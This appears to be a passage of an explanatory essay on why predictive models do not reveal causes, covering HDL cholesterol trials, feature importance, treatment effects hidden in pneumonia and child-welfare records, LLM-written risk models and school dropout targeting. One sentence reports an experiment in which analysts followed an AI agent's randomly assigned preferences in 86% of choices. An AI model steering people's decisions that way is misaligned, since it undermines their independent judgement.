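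*High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* describes how they then combined 14 common variants into a score and tested it on 12,482 cases and 41,331 controls. One standard deviation of extra HDL from these variants was associated with 0.93 times the odds. The confidence interval, 0.68 to 1.26, excludes the observational figure of 0.62 but not a smaller benefit. The same kind of analysis gave 2.13 times the odds for LDL, so the method could detect a harmful effect that doctors already accepted.

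Thomas and colleagues looked again at the LIPG variant in a larger dataset, with 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease and 424,528 controls. Carriers had 0.90 times the usual odds of the disease (interval 0.86 to 0.95), close to what the observational data had predicted. However, HDL-raising variants in two other genes, LCAT and LIPC, were associated with higher risk. For each standard deviation of extra HDL, the odds were multiplied by 0.64 if the rise came from the LIPG variant and by 1.28 if it came from LCAT or LIPC.

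If the amount of cholesterol in HDL itself protected the heart, these figures should agree. Thomas and colleagues suggest that this amount is a proxy for the rate at which HDL removes cholesterol from immune cells in the artery wall, which nobody measured. The LIPG variant may speed up that removal, while the LCAT and LIPC variants put more cholesterol into HDL without speeding it up. The genetic studies covered by *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* also linked larger HDL particles to higher risk, and medium-sized particles containing more cholesterol to lower risk.

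In *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014) analysed 185 variants while accounting for their effects on LDL and triglycerides (another blood fat), and concluded that HDL may be protective after all. In a similar analysis, Thomas and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation increase in HDL multiplies the odds by 0.86. This is a much smaller benefit than the observational 0.62, and it averages over many biological mechanisms that apparently don't all work in the same direction. Pleiotropy is also widespread, since only 36% of the HDL variants Thomas and colleagues examined had no detectable effect on the other blood fats, body mass, diabetes or blood pressure.

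### Trials of drugs that raise HDL

Drug companies tested the idea directly. Several developed drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL. There was some genetic support for this, as people with variants that make CETP less active have higher HDL and less heart disease, according to *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*. Three of the drugs had these results in large randomised trials:

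| Drug | Patients | Rise in HDL | Fall in LDL | Major heart and vascular events | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 25% | Rate 25% higher with the drug | Rate 58% higher with the drug |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 133% | 31% | 12.9% with the drug, 12.8% with placebo | Slightly fewer with the drug |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | 104% | 18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 10.8% with the drug, 11.8% with placebo | No significant difference |

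Torcetrapib was a poor test of raising HDL because it also raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues (2017), in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, note that researchers blamed such side effects for the deaths. A fourth drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by 30%, left LDL unchanged and did not reduce cardiovascular events.

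Evacetrapib had no such side effects, and it more than doubled HDL. Its sponsor ended the trial early because the drug was not improving the main outcome, which combined cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes, artery-opening procedures and hospital stays for unstable angina (confidence interval for the relative rate, 0.91 to 1.11). Deaths from any cause were less frequent with the drug (P = 0.04), but Lincoff and colleagues treated that comparison as exploratory because the main result was negative. They also report that evacetrapib improves the capacity of blood to draw cholesterol out of cells. The lack of benefit despite this improvement casts some doubt on the theory that cholesterol removal is the real protective factor, although patients took the drug for a median of only 26 months.

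The trial of anacetrapib did find a benefit, with a 9% lower rate of major coronary events over a median follow-up of 4.1 years (Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues, *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*). According to the American College of Cardiology's *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib Through Lipid Modification* (2017), heart attacks fell, coronary deaths were similar in the two groups, and the benefit seemed to emerge only after three years or more.

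That benefit is far too small to match the observational association with HDL. Anacetrapib raised HDL by 43 mg per decilitre, about 3.7 times the standard deviation among patients in the evacetrapib trial. If raising HDL by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a coronary event by 0.62, and this held over such a wide range, the odds should have fallen by roughly 80%. The trial summary *REVEAL* describes the benefit as proportional to the fall in LDL and possibly unrelated to HDL. This is the most likely explanation, since statins, which lower LDL, clearly prevent heart attacks. But it doesn't explain why evacetrapib failed despite lowering LDL by 31%, unless that trial was too short.

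Results for obicetrapib, the newest drug of this type, are ambiguous in the same way. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled 2,884 patients from trials lasting a year. HDL rose by 140% and LDL fell by 38%. Coronary deaths, heart attacks, ischaemic strokes and artery-opening procedures affected 3.9% of patients on the drug and 5.0% on placebo, a difference that could be chance (P = 0.16). Without strokes, the figures were 3.2% and 4.7%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Event rates varied with the levels of both LDL and HDL that patients reached, but the drug changes both, so this can't show which one matters. In *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), the drug's maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma, attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL, not higher HDL.

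A larger trial, PREVAIL, should give a clearer answer about obicetrapib, but even a clear success would not establish that raising HDL helps. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the expected date for interim results. The European Commission has already approved the drug, as Pharmaceutical Business Review's *EC approves Menarini and NewAmsterdam’s obicetrapib therapies* reported in September 2026.

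A doctor can still use a patient's HDL level to estimate their chance of a heart attack, because the association is real whatever its cause.

### Reading causes from coefficients and importance scores

Researchers often fit a model to predict a disease and then use it to identify the inputs that matter most. In a linear model they read the coefficients, and in a more complex one they calculate feature importance, a score for how much each input contributes to the predictions. Both describe the model rather than the causes of the disease. In the first example above, X has a coefficient of 0.5 and is the only input, so every method would rank it as the most important factor. That ranking correctly describes how the model predicts Y, but changing X would not change Y.

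A coefficient can even have the wrong sign. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model's inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Suppose a vaccine halves everyone's risk, from 10% to 5% among the old and from 2% to 1% among the young. In a town with 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people, 800 of the old and 200 of the young get vaccinated. Of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 42 catch flu (40 old and 2 young), compared with 36 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people (20 old and 16 young). A model without age as an input would correctly associate vaccination with more flu in this town, while a model that included age would estimate that vaccination halves the risk.

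Adding an input to a model can hide a real effect. Smoking causes lung cancer partly by damaging cells in the lungs. If a model had a perfect measure of that damage, and smoking acted only through it, the coefficient on smoking would be zero, even though quitting would still save lives. Statisticians call such an intermediate step a mediator. A researcher must already know something about the causes to decide whether an input is a confounder that belongs in the model or a mediator that doesn't.

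HDL is a real example. *Impact of risk factors for major cardiovascular diseases* analysed a long-running study of men in Uppsala, Sweden, 552 of whom had a first heart attack during follow-up. Each of the seven risk factors predicted heart attacks when analysed alone, but HDL was no longer statistically significant when all seven were in the same model. The other factors may have confounded the association with HDL, or HDL may work through one of them. The regression results would be the same in either case, so the genetic studies and the trials were needed.

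### Transformers trained on health records

The same problem affects much larger models. A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, learns from text to predict the next word. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapts one to predict a person's next diagnosis and when it will come. The model, Delphi-2M, covers 1,256 diagnoses and death. It learned from the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a study of about half a million British volunteers. On participants held out of training, its AUC averaged about 0.76 across diagnoses, and its predicted rates closely matched the observed ones.

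To see how earlier diagnoses affected the predictions, Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method (one applied to a model after training). SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by comparing what the model predicts with and without them. For one participant, a series of digestive diagnoses raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. This figure is useful as a warning, but SHAP would give the same one whether the digestive illnesses contributed to the cancer, an undiagnosed cancer caused the digestive illnesses, or something else caused both.

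Across the whole validation group, the influences that SHAP found between pairs of diseases were often symmetrical, with each disease raising the predicted rate of the other by a similar amount. Shmatko and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents diagnoses, with those that tend to occur together placed close to each other. A symmetrical score is no evidence of which disease, if either, causes the other.

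Some of the associations come from record-keeping. UK Biobank collects diagnoses from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the participants themselves, but not every source is available for every person. If someone has one hospital diagnosis on file, their hospital records are evidently available, so further hospital diagnoses are more likely to appear. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record. Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are often sicker. But Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete data, and the held-out records contain the same artefacts.

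Recruitment had a similar effect. Volunteers had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment and a sudden jump in deaths afterwards. A model can wrongly attribute that jump to whatever the study recorded on the day people joined.

Delphi-2M can model sequences of diagnoses over time, but Shmatko and colleagues "caution against interpreting these as causal relationships" that doctors could use to change a patient's future health. The uses they propose, such as choosing people for screening or forecasting how much care a region will need, depend mainly on prediction.

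### Planetary orbits, where the law is known

In medicine, nobody has a complete list of true causes to check a model against, but physicists have one for planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a force that depends on mass and distance, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and the same law applies to falling objects and tides.

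Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn anything like Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On held-out systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

They then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and looked for the law of gravity implied by the model's answers. To do this they used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of systems, it found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Each of the five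 samples gave a different, nonsensical formula. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law each time.

Part of this test is harder than it looks. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and a model trained only on orbits has little chance of inferring it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because an orbit does depend on how the force changes with distance, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

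An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead keep the information they need for their predictions and lose some of the rest. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict the next move and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had mistakes, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model's design changed the result. The earlier transformer had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were next to each other, and its internal map of space was still distorted after training. The researchers gave their new model continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions it saw during training so that it would learn to recover from its own small errors. These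 changes improved its predictions, but the model still described orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could see 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

The final change was to let the model see only the two most recent positions. The force then appeared in its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. For short time steps, it is easy to see why:

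next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A model with only two positions has no ellipse to fit. It only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that a general-purpose network can discover physical laws if it has a few simple built-in assumptions. The claim is fair, but they chose two positions because Newton's equations need only two. They also had to know about force to look for it, and they acknowledge that the network does not output Newton's equations. Their simulation was also simpler, with one planet and the same gravitational strength throughout.

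The model with the long memory, which resembled Kepler, predicted more accurately because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Anyone choosing between the two models by their test error would have picked the one with the poorer representation of force.

### Prediction as a source of hypotheses

Predictive models can still help researchers find causes by suggesting what to test. Lipton defends this use with the examples of smoking, which causes lung cancer, and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. A simple regression could reveal either association, which scientists could then investigate by other means.

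Smoking is a good example of how much work it can take to show that something that predicts an illness also causes it. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for decades, and some statisticians argued that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking itself has no effect, the hidden cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a cause. Other evidence also supported the view that smoking causes lung cancer. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit, and tobacco tar caused tumours in animals.

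HDL had much less of this kind of support. People whose HDL is one standard deviation lower have about 1.6 times the odds of a heart attack, a difference that fairly ordinary confounders could explain. The hypothesis was still reasonable, and the trials tested it, as Lipton recommends. But the trials were expensive, with more than 57,000 people enrolled in the three in the table, and patients taking the first drug died at a higher rate.

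Genetic studies are a cheaper way to filter such hypotheses, because they can reuse existing data. Voight and colleagues published their doubts about HDL in 2012, the year the evacetrapib trial began to enrol patients. But genetic studies can also reject too many hypotheses. The LIPG variant appeared to have no effect with 20,913 cases, but appeared to reduce the odds by 10% with six times as many.

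## Past treatment hidden in the outcomes

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how the patient would fare without hospital care. Medical records rarely show this directly, because they record how patients fared after whatever care they received. If certain patients did well because doctors gave them excellent care, a model trained on the records will rate similar patients as low-risk.

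In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) call this effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes "decision dependency." Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) their outcome without it. The recorded outcome Y is Y(1) for people who were treated and Y(0) for those who were not. A model trained on everyone's records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for people with inputs X under the decisions made at the time. Triage, or sorting people by how urgently they need help, requires E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if none of them were treated. The gap between the two grows with the share of these people who were treated and with how well the treatment worked.

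At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, staff investigated about half of the calls on record, and an investigation could lead to counselling and other services for the family. In about 25% of all cases, someone later reported the child again. Zhang and Coston estimate that this figure would have been 30% if staff had investigated nobody and 20% if they had investigated everybody. A model that predicts 25% on average is therefore well calibrated on the records, but it underestimates how often children would be reported again if staff turned the calls away.

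### Two ways to recover the untreated risk

Suppose past decisions depended only on the facts in X and on chance. Among people with the same X, the treated and the untreated would then have fared equally well without treatment, so the untreated can stand in for everyone:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The first step assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing outside X influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The second step holds because an untreated person's recorded outcome is Y(0). In practice, the builder trains the model only on untreated people.

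The other method uses weights. Let p₀(X) be the share of people with inputs X who went untreated. Each untreated person gets a weight w of 1/p₀(X), and each treated person gets a weight of zero. Then

E[wY | X] = (1/p₀(X)) · p₀(X) · E[Y | X, T = 0] = E[Y(0) | X].

Both methods also need overlap, meaning p₀(X) must be above zero wherever the model will make predictions. They also assume that treating one person doesn't change another's outcome.

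The results are the same if the finished model uses every input that influenced treatment. Weighting has an advantage if the model leaves one out. Take 200 patients whose doctors mostly treated the severe cases:

| | Treated | Untreated | Deaths among the untreated | Weight of each untreated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Mild cases | 20 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 |

Without treatment, 40% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones would die, or 25% overall. A model trained only on the untreated patients, without severity as an input, would predict 16%, because 16 of those 100 patients died. With the weights, the 8 deaths among severe cases count as 8 × 5 = 40 and the 8 among mild cases as 8 × 1.25 = 10. That makes 50 deaths among 200 patients, which is the correct 25%. Analysts use similar weights to estimate how a new policy would perform.

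A builder can check for overlap by counting untreated people of each kind. Hidden confounding is harder to rule out. If doctors treated patients who looked frail and nobody recorded frailty, the untreated patients were healthier than they appear in their records, and both methods will underestimate the risk.

### The pneumonia project

The best-known case of decision dependency comes from a mid-1990s research project, led from Pittsburgh, that tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 4.1 million Americans a year caught pneumonia outside hospital, that 1.2 million of them were admitted, and that treating a patient in hospital cost 18 to 28 times as much as treating one at home.

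In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers had each model pick the patients most likely to survive, then measured its error rate as the share of those patients who had died. Whether the models picked 10% or 60% of the patients, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When they picked about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died.

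One of the eight was a neural network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened to it. Caruana had worked on the original project. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. That was presumably the project's other dataset, which had 2,287 patients, because the network's lead on the 14,199 patients was only about 0.02.

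Another method produced readable if-then rules. On one dataset, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real because, according to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average. A model that recommended home treatment for low-risk patients might therefore have sent asthmatics home when they needed hospital care.

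The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or by retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't inspect it for other patterns of the same kind. They reasoned that pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

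This caution probably reduced accuracy only slightly on the 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues calculated in their 1997 study that a future study would need, on average, about 450,000 cases to show that one of the other models had a different error rate from logistic regression. But if the margin of 0.09 on the other dataset was typical, the researchers gave up a good deal of accuracy to avoid errors that nobody had yet found.

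### Why a held-out test favours the dangerous prediction

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die under intensive care, that 20% would die without it, and that 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics, so they would appear safer to send home than other patients. If the hospital sent home 1,000 asthmatics, 200 would die instead of 50.

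A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in the test records also had intensive care. The table compares three possible predictions by their average squared error on asthmatic patients.

| Predicted risk for asthmatics | Error on the hospital's records | Error if asthmatics go without intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| 11% | 0.0511 | 0.1681 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.1600 |

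The test ranks the three predictions in exactly the wrong order for triage, and more records would only make that ranking more certain.

If a few asthmatics had gone without intensive care for recorded reasons, the hospital could estimate the 20% untreated risk from them. But if every asthmatic received it, p₀ is zero and overlap fails. There are no untreated asthmatics to train on, and the weight would be one divided by zero. The records would be identical if the untreated risk were 2% instead of 20%, so no reanalysis of them can recover it. A program trained only on untreated patients would still produce a risk estimate for an asthmatic, usually the same one as for a non-asthmatic of the same age with the same test results. Users could not tell from the estimate alone that the training data included no asthmatics.

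In the real project, overlap failed for every patient, with or without asthma. All 14,199 had been in hospital, so their records contained no outcomes of home treatment. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that any model based on these data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home.

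Ambrosino and colleagues worked on a different gap between training and use. A rule-based model that treated all mistakes as equally bad was right about 90% of the test patients, but it labelled almost everyone low-risk, and 9.8% of those patients died. The project's doctors wanted that figure to be about 1%. The researchers reached it by counting a death among "low-risk" patients as 30 times worse than an unnecessary "high-risk" label. The new model labelled 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died, although its accuracy fell to 45%. But all 1,521 had received hospital care, so the 1% was still not an estimate of how many would die if treated at home.

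For many mild cases the assumption is reasonable, and home may be safer because patients can catch other infections in hospital. Testing it requires data from people who stayed at home, and the project's other dataset, of 2,287 patients, included some. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) used that dataset to check a scoring rule that the researchers had derived from the 14,199 inpatients. But doctors had chosen who stayed at home, so comparing home and hospital patients still requires assuming that there is no hidden confounding. The neural network that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 learned from both groups together, so it predicted the risk under doctors' usual decisions. The researchers had written in 1997 that a randomised trial would be the best way to check such predictions.

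### A model that people can read and edit

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. This kind of model calculates a separate score for each input and adds up the scores:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and β₀ sets the average risk. Logistic regression has the same form, but each f must be a straight line. Here, each f can be a curve of almost any shape, which the training program builds from many small decision trees. Because the prediction is a sum, a graph of each curve shows everything that input contributes on its own. This makes it a glass-box model, meaning one simple enough in form for people to see how each input affects the prediction.

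For example, a patient at the average risk of 10% has log odds of −2.2. An age of 86 adds about 0.35 to the log odds, which raises the risk to 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to about 30% or more.

The effect of some inputs depends on others. Cancer, for instance, raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of inputs, of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can view as a coloured map. The training program first fitted the single-input curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explained the remaining errors and kept the best ten, for a total of 56 terms.

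The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.849 and 0.846 for two methods that combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. People could read this model, and it was no less accurate than the others. But all five figures measure how well a model predicts deaths among patients in hospital, so they don't show which model would be safest for triage.

The graphs showed the old asthma pattern and others that the 1990s researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, may get care sooner and get more of it. Risk was lower when nobody had measured the patient's blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy. Risk jumped at around age 86, possibly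 because doctors treat the very old differently, although the jump may also be an accident of the data.

Caruana and colleagues did not test these explanations, which are guesses. In a later paper with other researchers, Caruana describes even the account of the asthma pattern as something that researchers "suspect", and mentions earlier care as well as more intensive care. The difference matters for triage. If asthmatics did well partly because they went to hospital sooner, when their pneumonia was still mild, then part of their low risk was real and would remain if they were sent home.

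### What editing the asthma term achieves

The later paper, *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), presents GAM Changer, a program for redrawing the curves of a generalised additive model. Working with a physician, the researchers used it to set the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model to zero, so that the model would treat asthmatics as average patients. They call this a conservative edit and a step in the right direction, and say further experiments are needed to find out whether asthmatics should have a higher score.

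In the invented example, the edit raises the prediction for asthmatics from 5% to 11%. They no longer look like the safest patients to send home, which removes the worst of the danger. But their true risk without intensive care is 20%, and the edited model underestimates it because it gives asthma no effect. The remaining error matters most for patients who otherwise look healthy. Suppose asthma multiplies the odds of death by the same factor for everyone, and an asthmatic's other results suggest a risk of 1%. The original model predicts 0.4% and the edited one 1%, but the true risk at home is 2%. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk of 1% or less would still send this patient home.

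The editor could give asthma a positive score instead, but where overlap fails, the records contain no information about how high it should be. The score has to come from a doctor's judgement or another study.

The edit also leaves the model's other terms unchanged. Wheezing is one of the inputs, and because asthmatics often wheeze, its curve may reflect some of the same intensive care. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make this worse, since the wheezing curve could then reflect more of the effect of that care. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs can change the remaining curves.

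GAM Changer displays how each edit affects accuracy on sample records, which helps users catch careless mistakes. When the researchers raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, accuracy fell by 0.0004. But this check is misleading for edits meant to undo the effects of past treatment. Such an edit should make the model predict the recorded outcomes less accurately, as in the table above, so a user who reversed every edit that reduced accuracy would restore the asthma pattern.

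Editors may also disagree. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try the program on a loan repayment model that rated people with almost no debt as less likely to repay than people with slightly more. Two raised the scores of people with little debt, one left the pattern unchanged, and another did not want to change it without consulting finance experts.

### Risk models written by language models

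People increasingly ask large language models (LLMs) to write the code for predictive models, and may let the LLM decide what the model should predict. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which expert analysts went along with their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, including which outcome to measure.

Zhang and Coston tested how 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic handle decision dependency. They tested six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. The tasks were to predict which children would be reported to a child-welfare hotline again, what patients' health care would cost, and how much jobseekers would earn. For each task, some people in the data had received help: an investigation and services, a place on a care management programme, or job training. The prompt described the data, included ten sample rows and asked for code.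 Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the prompt with different amounts of guidance and gave each one to each LLM 30 times.

They counted the code as correct if it trained the model on untreated people only, used the weights described above, or included the treatment as an input and set it to "untreated" when making predictions. They did not run the code. Another LLM scored the responses, and on this measure it agreed with a human check on 104 of 105 responses from newer models. The table gives the share of correct responses for three of the seven versions.

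| Guidance in the prompt | LLMs | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the situation | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the situation | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

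The plain description was a strong hint. The child-welfare version included two facts: an investigation might protect children and so affect later outcomes, and the code could use the investigation decision in training but not in the finished model. A user who can write that already understands most of the problem. Other users would probably write something closer to the prompt without guidance, although even that prompt included the fact that the investigated families were referred for services.

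The newer LLMs often described the problem without solving it. With no guidance, they did this in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses, 63 of which explicitly warned that the code did not predict what would happen without an investigation. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the problem in 28 of its 30 responses and solved it in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved it in 24. A warning is defensible, because the prompt literally asked for a model of the recorded outcome, but it doesn't help someone who copies the code without reading the explanation.

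The very low score in health care may matter less than it seems. Only 0.9% of those patients were on the programme, so even if it cut each member's costs by $10,000, the average cost per patient would fall by only $90. The error could still be large for the sickest patients if most of the programme's members came from that group. Zhang and Coston suspect that the LLMs did better on the employment task because its dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, and the LLMs may have seen it in training.

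Even when the LLMs wrote correct code, they usually didn't mention the assumptions the method depends on. When the prompt told them to train only on untreated people, the older LLMs named at least one of the necessary assumptions in 2.4% of their correct responses, and the newer ones did in 21%. Zhang and Coston's scoring is based on those assumptions being true, so it would count code that trains only on untreated patients as correct even for a hospital that had sent every asthmatic to intensive care.

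## High risk and benefit from help

A model that correctly estimates how people would fare without help still doesn't show whom to help. People at high risk may gain little from the help on offer, while others at moderate risk gain a lot. For a school that wants to prevent dropouts, let Y be 1 if a student graduates and 0 if the student drops out. The school then has three quantities to keep apart:

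- the risk of dropping out without help, 1 − E[Y(0) | X]
- the benefit of helping, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], which is the rise in the student's chance of graduating
- the value of the decision to help, v · benefit − c, where v is what an extra graduate is worth and c is the cost of a place.

If places are limited and all cost the same, the school does best by ranking students by benefit and filling places in that order until they run out or the next one would cost more than it is worth. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking by estimated benefit as a general result of research on targeting.

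### A hundred places

Suppose a school district has 100 places on a tutoring programme, at $1,000 each, and two groups of 100 students. In group A, most dropouts leave because they have to earn money, so tutoring changes little. In group B, most dropouts are failing mathematics.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Dropouts prevented by 100 places | Cost per dropout prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
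| Group A | 60% | 58% | 2 | $50,000 |
| Group B | 30% | 15% | 15 | $6,700 |

Even if a model estimated both groups' risks exactly, assigning places by risk would send them all to group A and prevent 2 dropouts. Giving the places to group B would prevent 15. If the district values an extra graduate at $20,000, spending its $100,000 on group A produces a benefit worth $40,000, and spending it on group B produces one worth $300,000. More data on who drops out would not change the assignment, because group A is at higher risk.

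### When ranking by risk works

Ranking students by risk is right when benefit rises with risk. If tutoring prevented a fifth of dropouts in every group, it would lower a 60% risk by 12 percentage points and a 30% risk by 6, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit would put students in the same order. If tutoring lowered every student's risk by the same amount, the order wouldn't matter.

Benefit also can't exceed risk. Help can lower a student's 3% chance of dropping out by at most 3 percentage points, so a risk model is useful for ruling out people who will be fine anyway. Real models are far from perfect, but one that could foresee exactly which students would drop out would do well even in the example. It would pick 60 students from group A and 30 from group B, and tutoring would keep 17 of them from dropping out, assuming it causes nobody to drop out.

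A district may also choose to help the students at highest risk because it thinks they have the strongest claim to support, even if fewer students graduate as a result. That is a judgement about fairness, and better estimates won't settle it.

Another reason to use risk is that benefit is hard to estimate. If the district ran a trial with 200 students from each group and tutored half of them, its estimate of the difference in benefit between the groups would have a standard error of about 9 points, while the true difference is 13. Where benefit probably rises with risk, ranking by risk may work better than ranking by such a noisy estimate. Good estimates of benefit may also go unused. In the pilot study cited by Liu and colleagues, caseworkers ignored the employment tool even though it based its suggestions on estimated effects.

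### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's education department launched in 2012, ranks students in grades 5 to 8 by their estimated chance of finishing high school on time. Its models use more than 40 inputs, including test scores, family income, race and school size. School counsellors mainly use the results to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommends starting with those labelled high-risk, about 11% of students. The help these students get differs between schools.

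*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. The AUC was 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The scores were poorly calibrated, understating students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores graduated more often.

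The ranking was less reliable across racial groups. White students with scores around 0.35 and non-White students with scores closer to 0.6 graduated at the same rate, 80%. A school starting with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

To find out whether the labels helped students, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. DEWS labels a student high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, is below 0.785. Students at 0.784 and 0.786 are almost identical, but only those at 0.784 get the label. A jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is therefore an estimate of

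E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | score = 0.785],

the effect of labelling a student high-risk instead of moderate-risk. Using 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The moderate-risk label raised it by 2.2 points compared with the low-risk one (−2.7 to 7.1).

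A gain of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile of Wisconsin's graduation rates and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no gain, even though they come from a whole state and the analysis covered only districts that used the system. The method measures the effect only near the cut-off, so it can't show whether the students at highest risk gain more or less than others. Wisconsin would need to know this to choose between ranking students by risk and ranking them by benefit.

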